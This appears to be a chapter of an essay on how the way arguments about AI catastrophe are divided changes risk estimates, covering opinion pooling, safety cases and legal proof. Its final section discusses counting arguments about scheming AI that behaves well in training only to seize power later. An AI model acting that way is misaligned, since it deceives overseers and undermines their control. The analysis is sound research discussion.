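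Suppose all three attack some opposing argument, each has a strength of 1, and the third is 50% similar to the others. One way to adjust for the similarity is to count the first in full, the second as 0 and the third as 0.5, for a total of 1.5. In the method that Amgoud and David use as an illustration, the opposing argument then has a strength of 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. Without the adjustment, the total would be 3 and the strength 0.25. These strengths are scores, not probabilities, so a forecaster can use them to rank arguments but not to work out how likely a catastrophe is.

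The method needs a measure of similarity. One measure in Amgoud and David's 2018 paper divides the number of premises that two arguments share by the number of different premises they have between them, then combines the result with a score for the conclusions, which is 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Suppose a larger argument has four premises, a smaller one uses three of them and no others, and the conclusions differ. The premises score 0.75 and the conclusions 0, so with equal weights the similarity is 0.375. A forecaster who used that figure as a discount would count most of the smaller argument again, even after accepting every premise of the larger one. Amgoud and David's preferred measure treats related conclusions as partly similar, but they prove that any measure meeting their main requirements must score a sub-argument as less than fully similar to the argument that contains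 it.

These measures are symmetrical, so they can't show which argument contains the other. *Similarity Measures for First-Order Logical Arguments*, by David, Delobelle and Mailly, introduces measures that depend on the order of comparison. In the example, the smaller argument's premises score 1 when compared with the larger argument's, while the reverse comparison scores 0.75. If the smaller argument's conclusion is also part of the larger one's, the smaller argument as a whole scores 1, and a forecaster could drop it and keep the larger. However, a score of 1 no longer shows whether the two arguments are identical or one contains the other.

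Shared premises are also an imperfect guide to shared evidence. Expert opinion and the second species argument have no premise in common, yet some of the experts may hold their opinion because of what humans did to other animals. When premises are worded differently, someone has to judge how similar they are. A forecaster applying these measures to AI Impacts' list would have to decide whether the second species argument is 30% or 80% similar to the one from non-aligned agents. Good's question of how much one argument adds for someone who already knows the other is no easier to answer, but the forecaster can multiply the odds by the answer.

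## Combining the arguments of several experts

Most people with a view on AI risk have expressed it in essays and interviews and have never filled in a table of probabilities. Anyone who wants to combine their arguments must first decide where one argument stops and the next begins. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to do this for almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman's guests include many AI researchers and company founders, and he often asks them about the dangers of AI.

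The process starts with a summary of what each guest said about AI and its effects. Two models separately break the summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compares the two versions and writes a final one. The models label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. They also add premises that the guest never stated but seems to rely on. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, compared the task to keeping software free of bugs for a hundred years. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex system free of bugs indefinitely. About three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one added premise.

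The models found 1,943 conclusions, and a typical chain of reasoning had about five premises. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones 5.47. The difference remained after Koçak and colleagues controlled for the topic and the guest's profession. They suggest that pessimists on this podcast may have felt they had to argue at greater length.

They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. For each contradictory pair, the models listed the claims on which the two guests disagreed and checked whether settling one disagreement would make another disappear. A disagreement that would disappear is "derivative", and one that would remain is a "root". Causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of the roots. Current facts made up only 19% of the roots, although they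 were 39% of the premises.

The models found seven disagreements between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the dangers are overstated. Three were roots:

- whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by bad ones;
- whether people will find countermeasures in time, as they have for earlier technologies.

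The other four, such as whether developers can add safeguards step by step, depend on how gradually superintelligence arrives. Someone who counted all seven separately would count that one disagreement five times. The remaining three may also overlap, since Yampolskiy's replies about well-behaved AI systems and about countermeasures both assume that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

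### Turning the chains into a number

Koçak and colleagues describe arguments and do not calculate a risk from them. If someone gave every premise a probability of 0.9 and multiplied, a pessimistic chain of average length would get 54% and an optimistic one 56%. Individual chains would differ much more. One with four premises would get 66%, and one with fifteen, the longest in the collection, would get 21%. Guests would therefore lose credibility whenever they, or the models, spelled out more of their assumptions.

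Eight of LeCun's fifteen premises are about rogue superintelligence, three are about biological and chemical weapons, and four are about manipulation and countermeasures. The models recorded three parallel routes to his conclusion that the catastrophic risks of AI are manageable. If each subject is one route, any one route is enough, and the premises are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 95%. But the conclusion covers all of these dangers, so it arguably needs every route to succeed, which lowers the probability to 21%. Some of the premises shouldn't be multiplied at all, such as LeCun's comparison with the development of jet engines, which supports his conclusion but isn't a condition for it.

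The number of chains also depends on which person or model divides the argument. Two doctoral students checked the method by reviewing the chains that the models had extracted from thirty summaries. The output of November 2025 contained 109 chains, and the output of June 2026 contained 200 from the same summaries. The students preferred the newer version and accepted 196 of its chains without reservation. One student had listed the claim that AI would concentrate wealth and power as a separate conclusion of the AI researcher Andrew Ng, while the models had made it a premise of another conclusion. The student thought both treatments were reasonable.

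Koçak and colleagues also grouped the chains about existential risk by the causal mechanism they describe, and found 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. The pessimists had fewer mechanisms despite having more conclusions (106 against 87). At the optimists' rate of 2.3 conclusions per mechanism, they would have had 46. Either the pessimists repeated one another more, or the models merged their arguments more readily. Neither explanation would show that the optimists have the stronger case.

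If each of the pessimists' 32 mechanisms is treated as an independent route with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk is 28%. If the forecaster still gave each mechanism 1%, the total would be 15% had the models merged them into 16, and 47% had they split them into 64. A consistent forecaster would raise the probability for each mechanism after a merger and lower it after a split, but has to know what the models merged to do so.

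### What agreement is worth

The most common pessimistic mechanism, in which a superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans, appears in fourteen chains from twelve guests. Together these chains may deserve more weight than one argument, since the guests may know different things or have checked the idea in different ways, but they are not fourteen separate arguments.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much information several sources provide when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose n sources each estimate some quantity, and their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance (the average squared error) by n. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, averaging removes less of the error, and the variance is (1 +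 (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single source. With k independent sources it would be 1/k times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be as good as the n dependent ones:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources correlated at 0.5 are therefore worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
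| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of sources can ever be worth more than two independent ones.

The formula applies to estimates of a quantity, but in a simple model it also works for arguments that change the odds. Suppose each of ten arguments would triple the odds of catastrophe by itself. If the arguments are independent, together they multiply the odds by 59,049 and take a forecaster from 10% to more than 99.9%. If random errors in the arguments follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the ten multiply the odds by 3 to the power of 1.8, or about 7.4, and the forecaster ends at 45%. For experts who give probabilities, Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as some smaller or equal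 number of independent ones, but that sometimes one can calculate only upper and lower bounds for that number.

Correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff who forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. With a correlation of 0.60, the formula treats the thirteen people at *Time* as equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. That number may be too low, because the formula needs the correlation between the experts' errors, and these are correlations between their forecasts, which agree partly because the experts are right. The correlation between errors can be calculated from past results for advertising sales, but there are no past results for AI catastrophe, so r has to be a guess.

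Broomell and Budescu modeled why experts' opinions are correlated. In their model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing pieces of evidence, and the correlation between those pieces is especially important. If two experts weigh all the evidence equally and make no random errors, they agree perfectly and the second adds nothing. If each instead relies on a single, different piece of evidence, their opinions are still as correlated as the two pieces are. So when one argument for AI risk largely contains another, an expert who has studied only the first will tend to agree with one who has studied only the second, although neither has copied the other. Broomell and Budescu also describe an earlier result by Hogarth, which implies that a new expert who thinks differently from the group can be more useful than a better one who thinks the same way.

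### Averaging probabilities

If the experts give probabilities, someone can combine them by a fixed rule, which is called pooling. The simplest rule is the ordinary (arithmetic) average. Another is the geometric average, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each possibility, takes the root (the square root for two experts, the cube root for three), and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Elkin and Pettigrew, who survey the subject in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), think that no single rule suits every occasion.

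Suppose two experts both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. The first gives 18% to misaligned AI and 2% to people misusing AI, and the second does the reverse. For simplicity, assume that only one of the two can happen. The arithmetic average is 10% for each kind of catastrophe, which adds up to 20%. The geometric average is √(0.18 × 0.02), or 6%, for each kind, and 80% for no catastrophe. These add up to only 92%, so we divide by 0.92, and the risk of catastrophe is then 13%. If we had asked the experts only about catastrophe as a whole, the geometric average would have been 20%.

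The experts might also disagree about why humanity will be safe. For example, the first might give a 72% chance that AI stays weak and an 8% chance that people control it well, while the second gives 8% and 72%.

| Possibilities that the experts judge | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| Two kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 20% | 13% |
| Catastrophe, two kinds of safety | 20% | 29% |
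| Two kinds of each | 20% | 20% |

Geometric averaging reduces the probability of an outcome when the experts disagree about its details. In the last row, they disagree equally about the details of both outcomes, so the reductions cancel out. These experts are perfectly consistent, unlike the forecasters in earlier sections, so the total changes only because of the pooling rule.

In 1981, the statistician Kevin McConway analysed this problem by requiring that a pooling rule give the same result whether one pools the experts' detailed probabilities and then adds up the kinds of catastrophe, or adds them up for each expert and then pools the totals. He called this the marginalization property. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that, under this property, the pooled probability of an event can depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, so listing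 another kind of catastrophe doesn't change it if those probabilities stay the same. If a rule must also preserve any opinion that all the experts share, and there are at least three possibilities, the only rules left are weighted arithmetic averages.

Each expert's weight has to be the same for every event, which is awkward when experts have different specialities. If we trusted only the first expert about misalignment and only the second about misuse, we would give each type of catastrophe a probability of 18%. Both experts give an 80% probability to no catastrophe, so the probabilities would add up to 116%.

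An advantage of geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether estimates are combined before or after the experts see new evidence, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose one expert gives catastrophe a 10% probability and another gives it 50%, and then both learn something that multiplies the odds by nine. Their estimates rise to 50% and 90%, which have an arithmetic average of 70%. But averaging first gives 30%, which the same evidence raises to 79%. Geometric averaging of the odds gives 75% in either order. It therefore removes the need to decide when to pool, but it requires a decision about how to divide the possibilities.

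Dietrich and List think arithmetic averaging can be defended as a fair compromise between experts' opinions, but not as the best way to use the information behind them. To make the best use of that information, they favour geometric pooling when the experts share all of it, and a rule that multiplies probabilities when the experts have private information.

Private information can make both averages badly wrong. Suppose both experts in the first example started at 15.5% for misalignment, 15.5% for misuse and 69% for no catastrophe. The first then found evidence that made misuse nine times less likely relative to everything else, and the second found equally strong evidence against misalignment. The first would now give misalignment 18% and misuse 2%, and the second would give the reverse. Someone with both pieces of evidence, if they were independent, would give catastrophe only 4.8%. But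 the experts would reach the same estimates if they had started at 2.4% for each kind of catastrophe, and the first had found equally strong evidence for misalignment and the second for misuse. Someone with both pieces of evidence, again if they were independent, would then give catastrophe 31%.

The two experts' final opinions are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those opinions can give the right answer in both. Asking the experts to divide their estimates into misalignment and misuse does at least show that they probably know different things, which would not be clear from two overall estimates of 20%.

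Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss rules that produce a range instead of a single number. One such rule turns estimates of 20% and 40% into the range from 20% to 40%. For the two experts, it gives a range of 2% to 18% for misalignment and the same range for misuse. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends would give a risk of catastrophe anywhere from 4% to 36%, although both experts say exactly 20%. One can avoid this by adding up each expert's estimates first and then taking the range of the totals.

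### Premises first or conclusion first

For an argument like Carlsmith's, one can pool the experts' answers for each premise and then multiply, or multiply each expert's answers and then pool the totals. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, give reasons for pooling the premises first. A group that does so reasons from premises to conclusions, as a person would, and doesn't treat an artificial combination such as "the economy will grow or carbon dioxide causes global warming" as a basic question. But they concede that no purely formal test shows which claims are basic. One can define the same set of possibilities from many starting points, so someone has to choose the premises, and this choice can affect the result.

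Medians show how large the effect can be. In each of these two groups, three experts estimate the probabilities of two steps, the second assuming that the first holds.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Product of medians | Median of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 25% | 9% |
| Group 2 | 90% × 50% = 45% | 50% × 90% = 45% | 10% × 10% = 1% | 25% | 45% |

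Both groups have a median of 50% for every step, so the product of the medians is 25% for each group. But the typical member of the first group thinks catastrophe is unlikely, while the typical member of the second gives it nearly even odds. Publishing only the medians for the steps hides this difference. For the same reason, the superforecasters' product of medians could differ from their overall median even if each forecaster is consistent.

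Adding up the experts' median estimates for each route to catastrophe can give a total lower than any expert's own estimate. Suppose three experts each put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, but each thinks only one route is possible, and each names a different route. Every route then gets one estimate of 30% and two of zero, so its median is zero, and the medians add up to zero.

If experts vote yes or no, pooling the premises can contradict pooling the conclusions outright. Philosophers know this as the discursive dilemma, from work by Christian List and Philip Pettit. Suppose three experts vote on the two premises of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne:

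| | AI will become extremely powerful | If it does, it will destroy humanity | AI will destroy humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A panel voting on the premises will therefore report that AI will destroy humanity, while one voting on the conclusion will report that it won't.

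Voting on the parts favours catastrophe when the parts are steps, but it favours safety when they are alternative routes to catastrophe. Suppose one expert expects a catastrophe from misalignment, a second expects one from misuse, and a third expects none. A majority then rejects each route, even though a majority expects a catastrophe.

This conflict is smaller when the experts give probabilities. If we replace every yes in the table with 90% and every no with 10%, and treat the second premise as a conditional probability, the average for each premise is 63%. Multiplying the two averages gives 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for the conclusion are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. The difference comes from Expert C, who thinks AI will probably never become extremely powerful but would expect disaster if it did. C's 90% for the second premise should count for less in the average,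 because C thinks the condition probably won't be met. If we weight each expert's answer to the second premise by their answer to the first, the average is 52%, and 63% of 52% is 33%. With this weighting, combining the premises gives the same result as averaging the experts' probabilities for the conclusion.

Dietrich and List found a related contrast between combining votes and combining probabilities. For both, they required the group's judgment on a premise to depend only on the members' judgments on that premise, and required the group to respect unanimous agreement. If the premises are logically connected in certain ways, the only yes-or-no rules that meet these conditions let one member decide everything. For probabilities, the rules that remain are weighted averages, which are much more acceptable.

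### "Dissolving" AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) produced an unusually low estimate of AI risk because of the order in which it combined the steps of the argument and different people's answers. It was an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Its author, who came from health economics, surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The respondents estimated the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that artificial general intelligence had already been invented. They also directly estimated the probability that such a system would escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

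The author combined the answers with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a spreadsheet picked one survey answer at random. It then multiplied the six numbers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Each result can therefore mix the opinions of up to six people. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, calculated using odds.

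| How the survey answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the direct estimates | 23.2% |
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply random answers, take the arithmetic average | about 10% |
| Multiply random answers, take the median | just under 3% |
| Multiply random answers, take the geometric average | 1.6% |

All five numbers come from the same 42 people. Dividing the argument into steps explains only the drop from 23.2% to 18.7%, and the rest comes from how and when one averages.

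The essay explains its low result by saying that one low probability lowers the whole product and a high one can't make up for it. This is true of a typical result but not of the arithmetic average. Suppose there are two steps, and half the answers to each are 10% and half are 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Most of them are low, but their average is 25%, the same as the product of the two average answers of 50%.

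Several readers on the EA Forum objected to the geometric average. One imagined an equal chance of facing a probability of 1% or 49%. The overall probability is then 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 makes $5 on average. The geometric average of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who relied on it would refuse the bet. Another reader pointed out that the high results alone rule out the headline figure of 1.6%. If there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that possibility contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

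The average number of alien civilisations is a poor guide to the probability that there are any. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but we would have a 50% chance of seeing nobody. In the AI calculation, by contrast, each result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the arithmetic average of the results is the overall probability.

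Some people defend geometric averages as a way to pool different people's forecasts, and the author thought the survey might count as such a case. But then, as with Carlsmith's and Soares's numbers, it would make more sense to multiply each person's answers before pooling. For example, if half of a group gives each of six steps a 90% probability and the other half gives each 30%, multiplying each person's own answers produces an average of 27%, while multiplying answers drawn at random from the group for each step produces an average of only 4.7%. The essay itself calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

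The author checked whether six steps were too many by merging some to leave four. Extremely low results became rarer, but the geometric average hardly changed. We should expect roughly this, because the geometric average of a product equals the product of the geometric averages, however one groups the steps. The match is only approximate here because the average is taken on the odds. So the 1.6% doesn't depend much on the number of steps in Carlsmith's list, though it could still depend on his choice to divide catastrophe into steps at all. One reader expected a similar survey about the steps to survival to produce a much higher risk estimate, and thought it would be just as unreliable.

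The author cared less about the 1.6% than about the spread of the results, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The author therefore considered it a priority to find out whether our world is one of the dangerous ones, since the right policies differ between the two kinds of world. This is sensible if the spread reflects discoverable facts, such as how hard alignment is. But a spread can also depend on how one divides up the uncertainty. A 10% risk can be an even chance of 1% or 19%, an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or a one in ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. The survey recorded how much people disagreed about each step, and we can't tell from that which of these descriptions fits the world.

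## What makes one division better than another

A forecaster can cut the case for AI risk in many ways, and each cut makes some judgments easier and others harder.

| Cut by | Example | Easier to judge | Harder to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal stage | Carlsmith's six premises | Early stages, for which evidence already exists | Late stages, which require imagining that all the earlier ones came true |
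| Period | Harms's hundred years | The next few years | Any single year far in the future |
| Actor | The Lifeboat Foundation's laboratories | How careful one developer is | How far developers would fail together |
| Type of failure | Misaligned AI, misuse, gradual loss of control | Which specialists to ask | Where one type ends and the next begins |
| Cause of survival | The four stories of Cappelen and colleagues | Whether a known safeguard deserves trust | Safeguards nobody has thought of |

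A consistent forecaster would get the same total from all five, so nobody can choose among them by asking which is correct. The choice depends partly on the purpose. A government that licenses laboratories may need a division by actor, while a foundation deciding whether to pay for work on misuse needs one by type of failure. For someone who mainly wants an accurate total, a good division has these features:

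- its parts exclude one another, or each part's probability is explicitly conditional on the parts before it;
- it includes a remainder;
- evidence could change someone's mind about each part separately;
- it cuts the case for catastrophe and the case for safety equally finely;
- nobody has added a part merely to move the total.

Overlapping parts or a missing remainder make the total wrong even when every number is right. The other features guard against human error, and people can reasonably dispute them.

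### How the parts fit together

Engineers have tested many of these ideas on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Some researchers now write safety cases for AI systems. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider an assessor who is 90%, 85% and 80% confident in the three sub-claims that support a claim. The assessor's confidence in that claim depends heavily on how the sub-claims relate to each other.

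| Relation between the sub-claims | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are linked | at least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must hold, and each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each deals with a separate, equal share of the dangers | 85% |
| All deal with the same dangers, and the strongest covers everything the others do | 90% |
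| All deal with the same dangers, independently | 99.7% |

The 76% figure uses conditional probabilities of 89% and 95% for the second and third sub-claims. A division therefore has to specify how its parts combine, as well as list the parts and give a number for each.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to an example from a 2025 paper on AI safety cases by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, in which the claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This requires that monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day (48%), that the developer then updates the safety case within five days (81%), and that it takes the system offline within a day of the safety case failing (56%). A cautious method that assumes nothing about how the sub-claims are related gives 0%, because the doubts about the three sub-claims add up to more than 100%. Multiplying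 the probabilities gives 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider exact because each later sub-claim is worded on the assumption that the earlier ones held. But the developer might also withdraw the function in time for another reason, such as a news report about the attack, so the 22% is better read as a lower bound.

Leaving out the conditions can do much more damage. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of calculating confidence in safety arguments and got implausible results from nine. They did not test the other three because those methods' published examples were missing or unsuitable.

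One of the nine methods assesses how often a system fails separately from how bad its failures are. Graydon and Holloway imagined a good system, whose worst failures are among its rarest, and a bad one, whose worst failure is its most common. The method rates the two identically because they have the same list of frequencies and the same list of severities, even though the expected harm from the bad system is about a million times higher. A forecaster who estimates how likely AI accidents are separately from how bad they tend to be can make the same mistake.

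### What the list leaves out

A remainder is useful only if it can change the result. Another method that Graydon and Holloway tested starts from an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. One of its inputs is the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When they cut that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system is safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor who thinks the list almost certainly omits something should surely be less confident than that.

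Bloomfield and Rushby would multiply instead. With 90% confidence that the engineers have dealt with the listed hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete, they get 76.5%. With 0.1% confidence in the list, they would get almost zero, though they say they would reject such an argument before calculating anything. Multiplying has the opposite fault, because it treats every system with an incomplete list as unsafe. If such a system still had a 60% chance of being safe, the correct figure would be 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 85.5%.

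### Questions that evidence can answer

A conditional tree avoids this problem by following both answers to every question. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter about turning arguments into probability networks, describes trees that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024. Experts looked for questions that would be answered well before 2100 and whose answers would change their estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by that year. According to the chapter, the questions they chose had nine times the information value of standard questions on forecasting platforms. Information value is roughly how much an answer is expected to change the forecast.

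A tree that follows both the yes and no answers to a question lets readers quickly check whether its estimates are consistent, which they can't do with a chain of steps that follows only the yes answers. The average of the two branches, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the starting estimate. The experts started from a 17% chance of extinction. They gave a 54% chance that an AI system's attempt to gain power would serve as a warning by 2050, and put extinction at 23.4% if this happened and 10.5% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.54 × 23.4 + 0.46 × 10.5, or 17.5%, close to the starting estimate. For a warning by 2030, the chapter gives a 37% chance of yes, with extinction at 31.6% after a yes and 14.3% after a no. These average to 20.7%, which is further from 17%. The mismatch may arise because averages across experts don't have to be consistent with each other, or because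 a figure in the chapter was copied wrongly.

Requiring evidence for each part rules out some divisions. A part about the year 2093 fails because nobody has evidence about that year in particular. Carlsmith's suggested premise that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general" also fails, because it covers too many claims at once.

Some questions in the case for AI risk will never have an empirical answer, such as whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which is Carlsmith's sixth premise. Merging this premise with a neighbouring one would make the neighbouring one harder to judge and hide how far he and the superforecasters disagreed. It often helps to make such a question a separate part, as long as the forecaster doesn't treat the answer as a forecast.

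### Equal detail and padding

Graydon and Holloway also found three methods whose results changed substantially when they regrouped the hazards. In one example, engineers argue that they have dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. They have good evidence for the first 19, very bad evidence for the 20th, and fairly good evidence for the 21st. One of the methods scores the argument at 0.765 out of 1, which counts as acceptable. If the engineers describe the first 19 hazards as a single hazard, the score drops to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence are the same.

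The long list scores well because nineteen good results outweigh one bad one. The bad result barely affects the score, which would have been 0.801 with good evidence for the twentieth hazard. An engineer who wanted approval could get it by splitting the hazards that are under control.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler case, in which an argument has two parts with confidence of 95% and 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first part into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and because a tenth of a test programme deserves less confidence than the whole. That is often true of tests, but it does little to stop somebody who wants a particular answer. Their own formula handles the problem better, because it weights each part by its share of the danger. If the first part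 had half the weight, its ten pieces must share that half, and the total stays at 72.5%. The error comes from weighting every part equally, which Graydon and Holloway found in every published example that included weights.

Even without a formula, people tend toward giving each listed possibility an equal share of the probability, so it seems wise to divide both sides of a question in equal detail. But equal detail is hard to define, and counting entries is too crude. There are fifty ways for an aircraft to crash and perhaps one way for it to land, yet listing forty-nine more kinds of landing wouldn't improve an estimate of the chance of a crash. A better test is to divide one side differently, leave the other unchanged, and see whether the first side's total probability changes. If it does, the forecaster's estimate depends partly on how the list is laid out.

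Padding also needs a test that doesn't depend on motives, because a step that a sceptic adds to lower the total may still be one that catastrophe requires. A useful test is whether any evidence bears on the new step but not on its neighbours. If the forecaster can't name any, they can merge the step with a neighbour and judge the two together. Suppose someone has no separate evidence for two adjacent steps and gives them 80% each, for a product of 64%, but gives the merged step 75%. Splitting the step has only added a second chance to be too cautious.

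### The conjunction paradox in law

English and American civil courts usually require the claimant to prove that each element of a claim is more likely than not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that this rule is hard to reconcile with probability theory.

Suppose a woman sues a driver. She must prove it more likely than not that he was at the wheel, that he drove carelessly, and that his carelessness caused her injury. If each element has a 70% probability, given the ones before it, she wins, even though the probability that all three are true is only 34%. Another claimant's whole case has a 48% probability, but she loses because she can prove two elements at 99% and the last at only 49%.

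The rule also makes the verdict depend on how lawmakers divide the claim. An element with a probability of 45% fails, but if lawmakers split it into two elements with a probability of 67% each, both succeed and the claimant wins on the same evidence.

One answer is to multiply the probabilities of the elements and require the product to exceed 50%. A claimant with three equally strong elements would then need about 79% on each. Cohen thought the courts would never accept that claims with more elements are harder to prove, but they are if every element has to be true. He preferred to replace ordinary probability in court with a scale on which a combination of claims is as well supported as its weakest member.

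Jurors could also judge the claimant's story as a whole, without scoring its elements. A consistent juror would still get 34%, but real jurors might give a higher figure, since people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, as they did with Bar-Hillel's marbles.

The American legal scholar Ronald Allen would have jurors compare the two sides' accounts. If the woman's account has a probability of 34% and the driver's account, that his brakes failed, has 20%, she wins. The remaining 46% belongs to accounts that nobody has put forward. But if the driver may answer only that something else happened, his account has 66% and he wins. The comparison is fair only if both sides have to be about equally specific. It is also unfair to compare a detailed story of AI takeover with the bare claim that things will turn out fine, or a detailed story of a safe future with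 the bare claim that something will go wrong.

Forecasters don't have to deliver a verdict, so they can report the product of their probabilities. The paradox still affects people who accept premises one at a time. As a juror, Eli Lifland would have found all six of Carlsmith's premises proved, though his probabilities for them multiply to 30%. A regulator who checks that a developer has probably controlled each hazard can make the same mistake.

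### Counting arguments about AI goals

These criteria still leave many acceptable divisions, and nothing in nature singles one out as right. This does no harm as long as the probabilities come from evidence and the forecaster adjusts them to fit the parts. But it matters a great deal when the division itself determines the probabilities, as it does with the principle of indifference, by which people give every possibility equal weight when they have no reason to favour any.

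Some arguments about the goals of future AI systems seem to depend on how the possibilities are divided. In a later report, *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers systems that behave well in training only as a way to gain power afterwards. His counting argument goes roughly like this. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but almost any goal would give a schemer a reason to play along. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

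The estimate depends on how we group the possible goals. Suppose a thousand goals would lead a system to do well in training, and 999 of them would make it a schemer. If we weight each goal equally, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. If we instead weight two types equally, schemers and non-schemers, it is 50%. If we then divide the non-schemers into systems that want to help people and systems that only want high scores, we have three equally weighted types, and the chance falls to 33%.

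Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack the argument by constructing a parallel one with a false conclusion. A neural network that learns the real pattern in its training data must give particular answers to new questions, while one that memorises the data can answer them in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn the pattern, so by this reasoning we should expect every network to memorise.

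One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that get all 992 sums right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions would fail on new sums, but the network learned to add. It did so even though networks can represent functions that fail on new data. In another experiment, researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. These networks lay close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

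Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith told them he puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that one could have said the same about memorising.

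Several readers replied that this count was of the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Simple behaviour leaves more of the settings free, so more networks produce it. For example, if programs are 100 bits long and the rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs can add. If storing the training answers takes 90 bits, only 2¹⁰ programs memorise them. Programs that add then outnumber programs that memorise by a factor of about a billion trillion, so a count of programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

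One of these readers thinks the corrected count still favours schemers. "Have some goal or other" is a shorter instruction than "have the goal of being helpful", and any goal will do if the system is clever enough to see that it should pretend to be helpful. This argument works only if the system can already deceive over the long term. A reviewer of the essay asked what the counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. After a coin has landed heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, a guess of 60% for its bias need not be far off, even though almost every possible value is wrong.

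The same reviewer pointed to an experiment in which a game-playing system learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end in training. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training games fixed this. Someone who counted all the strange goals that fit the modified games would not have predicted that the problem could be fixed so easily.

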